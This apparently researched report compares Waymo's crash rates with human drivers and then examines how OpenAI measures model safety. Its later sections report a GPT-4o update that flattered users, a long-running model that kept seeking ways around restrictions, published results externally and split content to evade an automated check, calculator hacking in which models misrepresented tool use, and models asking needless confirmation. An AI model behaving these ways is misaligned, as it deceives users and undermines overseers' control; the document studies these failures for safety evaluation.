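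| Area | Waymo's reportable crashes per million miles | Human drivers' | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Austin's result comes from two crashes, so the interval is wide. Waymo's rate there could have been anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo's cars have since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and the hub shows 84% fewer injury crashes there.

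Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. Comparing the two human benchmarks for injury crashes helps explain the gap. The middle column applies Waymo's correction for under-reporting to the IIHS figures.

| Area | IIHS, police-reported | IIHS, corrected for under-reporting | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
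| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

Waymo's benchmark and the one from Teoh and colleagues agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is 3.6 times as high in San Francisco. The most likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including its suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its taxis drive. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but it makes the San Francisco result depend heavily on this weighting.

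San Francisco also accounts for more than half of the 58 serious crashes expected from human drivers. If Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes there were 3.6 times too high, the expected total would fall to about 34, and Waymo's three crashes would still be a 91% reduction, with an interval whose lower end is 74%. The claim that Waymo's taxis have far fewer serious crashes on these streets therefore holds even under the largest disagreement between the two benchmarks.

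A weakness of the IIHS study is that judging whether a crash was reportable is subjective. The judgements do correlate with police involvement, which the federal reports mentioned in 68% of the crashes rated reportable and 16% of those rated not reportable. The study also depends on Waymo for its mileage data, since no national rule requires companies to report mileage.

### Which crashes driverless cars avoid

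*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses the federal reports in another way, comparing the mix of crash types between driverless and human-driven cars. The comparison needs no mileage data, so it can include every company, but it cannot show which group crashes more often. A language model sorted the reports' written descriptions into the crash types used in a national sample of police-reported crashes.

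Under every definition of a reportable crash, two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share in which one car turns across another's path was less than half the human share, and the share involving a single vehicle was at most 0.56 times the human share. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind, while human-driven cars do each equally often.

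Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than into the back of human-driven ones. This gives no sign that driverless cars cause more rear-end crashes by braking abruptly, but the interval for the figure just includes no difference, so the data don't rule out some effect of this kind.

Jang also found two problems with the data. Companies often tow a driverless car after a minor knock because it can't resume driving by itself. Counting every tow as a sign of a severe crash makes driverless cars seem to have ten times the human share of severe reversing crashes. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no severe reversing crashes remained. The companies also write the crash descriptions, and the language model's classifications tended to follow their account. The recorded points of contact showed a driverless car striking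 another vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result.

About half of the driverless cars in these crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Injuries occurred in 28% of the driverless crashes that Jang compared and 66% of the human ones. Leaving out empty cars raises the driverless figure to 44%, so they account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that an airbag deploys whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is a good answer for the overall result, but part of the fall in injuries still comes from empty seats. Teoh and colleagues note that society may reasonably count that part as a benefit, unless empty taxis add enough traffic to cancel it.

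They also warn that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not make a driverless car "safe". The human rate includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Waymo says that when it assesses its cars' ability to avoid collisions, it compares them with an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. It can't make the same comparison with real crash rates, because nobody records how many miles such drivers travel.

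### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

Waymo's taxis have driven 271 million miles, almost the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a record without a death. But their figure used the national death rate, and Waymo's taxis drive on city streets. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles there, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. That is twice the national death rate, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about 6 fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage.

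Waymo does not show deaths separately on the hub, saying it has too few miles for a significant result. Any fatal crashes are included in the three serious ones, and the conclusion depends on how many of the three were fatal.

| Fatal crashes among the three | 95% interval for Waymo's rate, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 61% |
| 1 | 0.4% to 93% |
| 2 | 4% to 120% |
| 3 | 10% to 146% |

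The record could therefore show a lower death rate only if at most one of the three crashes was fatal. That threshold is approximate, because the expected 6 is an average over four urban areas and isn't adjusted for the streets Waymo uses. A separate count of deaths would be useful even if the result weren't significant, because readers could calculate the interval themselves.

Waymo cites a simulation instead of a count, using fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is evidence that the software avoids fatal mistakes people make, but because every scenario came from a human crash, the simulation cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

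### One rate for many versions of the software

Waymo pools the miles of every software version it has used without a driver. Splitting them by version would leave too few crashes in each group, and newer versions dominate the total anyway because the fleet has grown quickly. Insurers pricing coverage for driverless cars face the same difficulty. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each release as a sudden change in risk and notes that dividing the miles by version, area and period leaves few in each group.

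According to the hub's figures, human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles on these streets. Showing with 95% confidence that a new version is no worse than human drivers would therefore take about 14 million miles without a serious crash. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it could cover that distance in under four weeks. But showing that the new version is no worse than Waymo's own record of 3 serious crashes in 271 million miles would take another 271 million miles without one, or more than a year of driving.

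A bad update could go unnoticed in Waymo's pooled crash rate. Suppose a version has ten times the serious-crash rate of earlier ones and stays in use for four weeks, or 16 million miles. It would cause about two serious crashes on average, with a 17% chance of causing none. Two more crashes would lower the pooled reduction only from 95% to 92%. Waymo therefore has to detect such a change by testing before release, or by tracking events that happen more often than serious crashes.

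### Passing stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the regulator opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, after media reports. Austin's school district later documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

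The fault was in the software's decision to start moving again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus and then proceeded before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo also told the agency that it had designed the software to avoid delaying priority vehicles such as buses. This design may therefore have contributed to the hazard, and a more accurate bus detector would not necessarily have removed it.

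Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025, but CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the Austin district recorded another violation on 1 December. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars. A recall for a software fault means an update, which the cars already had. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to investigate whether the recall had worked. The agency said that most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

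None of this shows up in the crash rates. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so the violations it covered aren't counted in any column on the hub. Miles are also the wrong measure of exposure for this hazard, because the cars can only make this mistake when they meet a stopped school bus. If they had met 3,000 such buses since March and stopped correctly every time, Waymo could use the 3/n limit to claim that they fail less than once in 1,000 encounters. Waymo's reply doesn't give the number of encounters, and the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A lack of citations also doesn't rule out violations that nobody noticed or reported.

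Software may not be the only reason Waymo cars pass stopped school buses. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) describes a January 2026 case in which a car stopped behind a school bus and asked a remote worker for help. The worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present, and the car drove on. If that account is right, Waymo also has to show that its remote workers rarely make such mistakes. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining an incident on 12 January and similar ones in Austin.

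### Freeways, floods and a power cut

Waymo's cars also made mistakes in places the comparison leaves out. In April and May 2026, several failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May, recalled 3,800 cars in June and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on a Californian freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing the traffic. The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo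 said the recent construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

Waymo leaves freeways out of the hub's comparison, so even a fatal crash with a road worker on a freeway would not have changed the percentages. The three cars in one construction zone also show why crashes in such a fleet may not be independent. The cars run similar software, so a situation that one handles badly can cause the same error in others. Several crashes could then happen in one night, and an interval calculated as if crashes were independent would be too narrow.

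The hub's comparison covers five areas, which do not include San Antonio. In late April 2026, a Waymo car there detected that the water on a flooded stretch of road might be too deep, but it only slowed down and drove in, HeadTopics reports. In May, Waymo paused service in parts of Texas and Georgia because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

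During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo taxis stopped at dead traffic lights and blocked the streets. HeadTopics reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. A patient could die from such a delay without any Waymo car being in a crash. Human drivers also stop at dead traffic lights, but dozens of them are unlikely to get stuck there for the same reason.

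These events are consistent with the crash figures, because a fleet can prevent dozens of serious injuries at junctions and still have a specific fault that endangers schoolchildren or road workers. The lack of collisions so far is weak evidence that such a fault is safe. The Nimrod's fuel leaks went 30 years without causing the kind of fire that eventually destroyed one of the aircraft. Regulators have to decide about each fault separately, and they need counts of near misses and of the situations in which the fault could occur.

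### Waymo's own safety case

Waymo says it decides whether its cars are safe enough before each release, through a safety framework and a safety case, and uses crash data afterwards to check whether that process works. It does not claim that its crash rates settle the question. The top-level goal is an absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo breaks this goal down by kind of hazard, sets acceptance criteria, and assesses each new combination of software and hardware against them. The assessments cover the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and how the company operates the fleet.

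A safety case is the right structure for hazards that crash rates miss. A claim such as "the car stays stopped until the bus has pulled in its arm" can have its own test and limit, and neither requires a child to have been hit. The part of the argument about operations can cover remote workers and power cuts. The safety case also has to cover a new version before it has driven on public roads, when it has no crash rate.

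The hub describes the method but omits the limits, the test results and the list of open hazards, so outsiders cannot check this argument as they could check SMIRK's. Waymo says the safety case includes an independent analysis of whether its approval process is appropriate, but does not say who does it. Waymo does report an outside audit, but it covers only the remote-assistance programme, which is one part of the argument.

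The school-bus violations test how Waymo maintains its safety case. The reports that continued after the software update were a defeater for the claim that the update had removed the hazard. Waymo could have responded by changing the software again or by narrowing the operational design domain until it had better evidence. The Austin school district had suggested the second option when it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children travel to and from school. NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it had done so.

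California narrowed the cars' operating domain when it closed its freeways to them. According to CBS News, the state will not consider lifting the restriction until Waymo shows that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo cannot show this with miles driven on city streets.

Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so they give regulators less useful data than Waymo's voluntary figures do. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable or possibly reportable driverless crashes involving Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in 2023, but could not calculate a crash rate. They want NHTSA to require every company to report its miles by month and location, and to record who or what was driving just before each impact. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*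 (2026) that the present system is not good enough for continuous monitoring if driverless fleets expand on a large scale.

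## Why no fixed set of metrics covers a general-purpose model

Waymo's crash rates did not reveal that its cars were passing stopped school buses, but once regulators knew about the problem, they could define it, count it and ask for a fix. The developer of a general-purpose model has a harder task, because the model has so many possible uses that the next problem may be of a kind nobody is measuring. OpenAI has described two such problems in its own models.

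### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed delusional statements. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could tell from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

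OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of prompts | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between two answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
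| Conversations with expert testers | How the model feels to use | Some said it felt slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Nobody had asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI went with the good numbers over a few people's impressions and later called this the wrong decision.

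The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. According to Slashdot's summary of the investigation, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns and was overruled because the trial showed that users kept coming back. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports an earlier sign, a wave of puzzling emails that the company's leaders received in March from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT.

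The trial measured what users liked, but people can like an answer that is bad for them. A small trial would also miss rare harm. Suppose 10,000 people had taken part and none had come to serious harm. By the 3/n limit, the update could still have seriously harmed up to 1 user in 3,300. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so at that rate 150,000 people would be harmed.

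### The model that kept trying

The second case involves a model that OpenAI designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that limited internal use revealed failures the company's existing tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it found a way around after about an hour and published its results outside the company. In another, it got past an automated check by splitting up what the check was looking for.

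OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

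OpenAI gives no counts for these results and acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour. The results also cover only internal use of this model. They exclude a test from the same month, described in a later section, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face.

OpenAI knew about sycophancy but did not test for it, so a longer list of metrics could have prevented the first case. The second case is stronger evidence that such lists are incomplete, because earlier models had stopped too early to show the behaviour.

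### No operational design domain

Khlaaf argues that the risk of a general-purpose model is "intractable" to evaluate because the model has no operational design domain. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and nobody certifies a generic vehicle for every use. She thinks it would be equally unproductive to start by evaluating a general-purpose model for every conceivable task.

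An incident rate needs a measure of exposure, and no single measure suits a chat model. Messages are a sensible unit for counting insults, but emotional dependence may take months to develop, so a rate per message would make it look negligible.

The operational profile also changes. OpenAI said after the withdrawal that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Suppose a model gives harmful flattery in 1 of every 1,000 messages that ask for personal advice and 1 of every 100,000 other messages. If requests for advice grow from 2% to 10% of messages, the overall rate rises from about 3 to about 11 per 100,000, even though the model has not changed.

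A company that runs its own chat service can partly solve this by sampling real conversations to measure the current usage profile. OpenAI built tests for its next main model from conversations that resembled real use. "Intractable" is therefore too strong a word for estimating the rate of a named behaviour on a service the developer can observe. But logs can't show next year's profile, and a developer that releases a model for others to run may have no logs.

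A general-purpose model also has no defined limit on its inputs, which is a deeper problem. Borg and colleagues could say that SMIRK's safety case did not cover rain or a second pedestrian. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, note that the description of an operating domain depends on people's understanding of how conditions vary, and that this description shapes data collection and testing. If no input is out of scope, testers have nothing to check their coverage against.

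*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, adds that to build a narrow tool, developers had to settle the task's boundaries, where the data would come from and what behaviour could be measured. An organisation can deploy a general-purpose model without settling these questions first.

### Harms that nobody has listed

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts, groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects that the experts did not discuss how complete its lists of risks are or how they chose what to include.

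Incomplete hazard lists are a problem for every kind of system. The Nimrod's analysts overlooked the fuel that overflowed from a valve, and Khlaaf calls identifying all hazards a common challenge. But a model that gives advice, writes programs and acts on a computer can contribute to a far wider range of harms than an emergency-braking system, which can cause harm in only a few ways, nearly all involving a collision.

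OpenAI's own tests have grown as problems appeared.

| Problem | How it came to attention | When OpenAI added tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The GPT-4o update of April 2025 | After the withdrawal |
| Emotional reliance | Already a research topic by May 2025; in August, OpenAI called the area hard to measure | October 2025 |
| Evading restrictions during long tasks | Limited internal use in 2026 | Before it restored access |

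Emotional reliance was hard to measure partly because it seemed rare. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* observed that even users without delusions could form powerful bonds with a model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes the tests that followed, which were possible only once people had defined the harm. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts and reports that an update cut undesired responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

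### Harm that happens after the answer

Dobbe also argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who use it, and never of a model alone. Suppose a chat model tells two people to trust their instincts. One is choosing wallpaper, and the other has decided to stop taking medication for psychosis. If neither mentions what they are deciding, a grader has to give both answers the same score.

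The warehouse truck's engineers could calculate the risk of missed images from speed and braking distance, but nobody has such a formula for the effect of a flattering answer. Researchers can still study the effect directly, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which sycophantic models misled beginners solving problems and made people overconfident. This objection therefore counts against metrics that score only the model's output, and developers can respond by also measuring effects on users.

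The long-running model's failures followed the same pattern. Each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved, so OpenAI's new monitor follows the whole sequence.

### Tests that go out of date

Unlike pedestrians, who don't choose clothes to evade a detector, attackers search for requests that a model will answer when it should refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests with known jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On requests about non-violent crime, the stronger version of GPT-5 avoided an unsafe answer 99.5% of the time. If an attacker could make 200 independent attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. Attackers also reuse and share whatever works, so the inputs in real use shift towards those on which the model fails. Developers can hire people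 to look for new attacks, but the results depend on who is looking, so they can't serve as a fixed metric.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI's recent models were scoring almost perfectly on its standard set of forbidden requests. The company said that the set no longer gave a useful signal and introduced a harder one with longer conversations. An easy test is still worth running, because it would show if a new version were much worse.

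A test made for short tasks is a more serious problem, because it can't show what a model does after an hour of failed attempts. Lee and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour can change qualitatively with its size, its instructions or further training, so some hazards appear only in tests that resemble real use. A capable model may also detect that it is being tested, as the next section discusses.

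### Metrics that become training targets

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training the GPT-4o update. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also relied partly on the same kind of rating in the user trial, but such ratings are poor evidence that training did no harm if the training taught the model to win approval.

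Yang and colleagues cast some doubt on how much such ratings matter. They tested three small open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, in which models learn from people's preferences between answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This suggests that sycophancy mostly comes from earlier training, but it does not settle why one version of GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the one before it.

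OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main version. That alone would be weak evidence, because a model can learn to satisfy the grader without becoming more honest. OpenAI also sampled real answers in early trials and found 69% less sycophancy among free users and 75% less among paying ones. These figures are more convincing, but if OpenAI used the same grader, both would leave out any flattery it can't recognise. A test kept out of training would help, just as SMIRK's developers kept some pedestrians for verification.

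### Measuring a behaviour once it has a name

Despite these objections, developers can measure the rate of any behaviour they can specify, and the GPT-5 figures support this. However, specifying a behaviour well takes more work than naming it.

SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark, measures whether a model gives way when a user objects. On maths questions, models gave way more often when the objection came before their answer (62%) than after it (57%). Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that the early objections always named an alternative answer, while the milder late ones did not. When they added an alternative to the late objections, models adopted the user's answer 14 to 50 percentage points more often. Once the wording matched, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five setups they tested.

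Researchers can correct faults like this, but "sycophancy" also covers several behaviours that may not change together. Yang and colleagues' results for one model, SmolLM3, show how far these behaviours can diverge.

| Benchmark | What counts as sycophantic | After initial training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 65.9% | 42.6% |
| Perez | Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 71.4% | 91.7% |
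| ELEPHANT | Protecting the user's self-image, for example by validating their feelings or avoiding direct advice | 41.2% | 74.5% |

The same training made the model less sycophantic by one measure and much more sycophantic by the other two. *PARROT* (2025) notes that the scores on the four tests in another benchmark, Syco-bench, correlate at less than 0.3, so one score explains less than a tenth of the variation in another. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) identifies five ways of measuring sycophancy, most of which involve no human judgement, although the term is supposed to mean seeking human approval. A developer can therefore report a valid rate of sycophancy only if it specifies which kind it measured.

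### Restricting the use

Khlaaf proposes assessing the risk separately for each intended use. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) similarly lists restricting a system to a specific use as a way to reduce the risk from unforeseen failures. Lee and colleagues apply their safety-case method to a government system that helps evaluate tenders. The owner of such a system can say who will use it, which documents it will process and which mistakes matter, and can then measure those mistakes.

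This works for an application built on a general-purpose model if the owner can keep people from using it for anything else. It does not help with an open chat service, which is meant to accept almost any request. Dobbe's conclusion that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron would follow if safety required evidence for every use in advance, but engineers have always accepted some remaining risk, and they can limit how many people are exposed to it. OpenAI did this with the long-running model by restricting who could use it and monitoring what it did.

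### Thresholds as imperfect proxies

A developer can also act on a measure that it knows to be imperfect. OpenAI applied its safeguards for "High" biological and chemical capability to the stronger version of GPT-5, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Such a precaution makes sense when adding unnecessary safeguards would do much less harm than omitting necessary ones. But it only covers harms for which somebody has set a threshold.

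After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI promised to let proxy measures or testers' impressions block a release, even when user trials looked good. This could help with unlisted harms, because a tester can notice that something is wrong before anyone has a metric for it. In a safety case, the remark that the model felt "slightly off" would have been a defeater, and somebody would have had to investigate it before release. Some investigations will find nothing, however, and a company under pressure to release may come to treat the impressions as a formality.

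### Why the list cannot be shown to be complete

Metrics can be valid for the behaviours they measure under a stated profile of use, but they cannot show that the developer has identified every behaviour that matters. Good results on a hundred tests are evidence about an untested behaviour only if those results tend to correlate with it, and even different tests of sycophancy often don't correlate with each other.

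A developer can at least estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of incidents. If a company has logged 400 incidents and 12 of them are the only one of their kind, the estimate is 3%. But the calculation assumes that the model and its use stay the same, and it counts a trivial new kind of incident the same as a catastrophic one. It would have been of little use to OpenAI for a model that could work for much longer than any before it.

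Feakins and colleagues reject the argument that a model is safe because its developer found nothing wrong before release. Engineers consider an aircraft safe partly because of the decisions they made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, not only because it did not crash in tests. A model's developer has fewer such decisions to point to, so more depends on detecting problems early in use, while few people are exposed. If a fault that nobody listed in advance seriously harms 1 in 100,000 users a week, a release to all 500 million users would harm 5,000 people in the first week. A release to 1% of them would harm about 50, which is still enough to reveal the fault if someone is checking for harm as well as counting thumbs-up ratings.

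## Forecasting how often ChatGPT will misbehave

OpenAI kept adding tests as problems with ChatGPT appeared, but a score on difficult prompts doesn't show how often a behaviour will occur in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to forecast this. The OpenAI researchers took real conversations with one model, had its successor write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. They then counted bad replies in real use of the successor and compared the two figures.

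### Replaying old conversations

The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model grade every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
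5. After release, run the same search and the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

Because the messages are a random sample, they have the operational profile of recent use, which a set of hand-picked prompts lacks.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to falsely claiming to have finished work. GPT-5 was used only as a source of earlier conversations, so the researchers forecast each kind of misbehaviour for the other three releases, making 60 forecasts in all.

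The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and looked at the real rates the next day. The main results therefore use forecasts made after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the real rates.

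### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI usually tests this with difficult prompts, taken from real use, that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the simulation on 13 cases in which the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%).

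Tests on difficult prompts can wrongly suggest that a newer model will misbehave more often in real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to difficult prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate of unsafe answers on this topic in real use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. The simulation had forecast a fall from 26 to 14 per 100,000.

The gap between 92% and 54% overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors were ties in which they predicted no change, because no model failed any of the prompts about extremism. The 13 cases also exclude behaviours that changed little, and nobody knows before a release which ones those will be. Across all 27 comparable cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

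A developer could instead act when a method predicts at least a 1.5-fold change. Under that rule, predictions from the simulation were right in 10 of 12 cases and those from the difficult prompts in 13 of 17, a difference too small to show which method is better.

### Assuming that nothing changes

The forecasts of actual rates also look accurate at first. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Across the 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

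But the 20 behaviours differ so much in how common they are that any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates gives about 0.87, and a median error that is also about 1.5 times.

Williams and colleagues had preregistered the claim that their simulation would beat this simple assumption, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The score depends on the probability each forecast assigned to the number of cases later found, so a few large errors on common behaviours can decide the result.

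| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

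The forecast for tool results was excellent, whereas assuming no change would have missed a threefold rise. The forecast of fewer untrue statements was wrong by enough to cancel that advantage. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining shortfall.

The simulation did better on behaviours whose rates changed a lot. For eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to the actual rate than GPT-5.2's rate was. This comparison is partly circular, because using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast assumes no change, and so must do badly on behaviours that changed. But a forecast of no change can never predict a rise, so the simulation is useful for giving warning even if it is no more accurate on average. When its forecast differs sharply from the last release's rate, the developer has a reason to investigate that behaviour before release.

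Such a forecast needs a wide margin if it is used as evidence for a safety case, because the largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. To allow for an error that large, a developer who could accept 100 cases per 100,000 replies would need a forecast below 5 per 100,000.

### Calculator hacking

The behaviour with the largest error was calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model does arithmetic with its browser tool but behaves as though it had searched the web. For example, if a user asks for 17% of 2,340, the model might use the browser tool to calculate 397.8, then present this as a search. The answer is right, but the user is misled about where it came from. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the developers wanted.

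Williams and colleagues report that their automated search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Calculator hacking is the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they know of in ChatGPT during the period. They call the result limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour that they found in hindsight.

The method therefore detected calculator hacking and then badly underestimated it in a later model, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies instead of 35.2. To find out why, the researchers ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. This let them split each error into two factors:

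real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate in second simulation) × (rate in second simulation / forecast)

The real rate and the second simulation involve the same model and the same kind of messages, so the factor between them measures how much the simulated environment differs from the real service. The other factor measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's, which was at most about 2.5 times for every behaviour. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 21 / 2.5, or about 8.

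The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live service. They have since fixed this, so the largest errors should shrink if they are right. A developer can check the environment before the next release by simulating the old model on its own conversations and comparing the simulated rates with the known ones.

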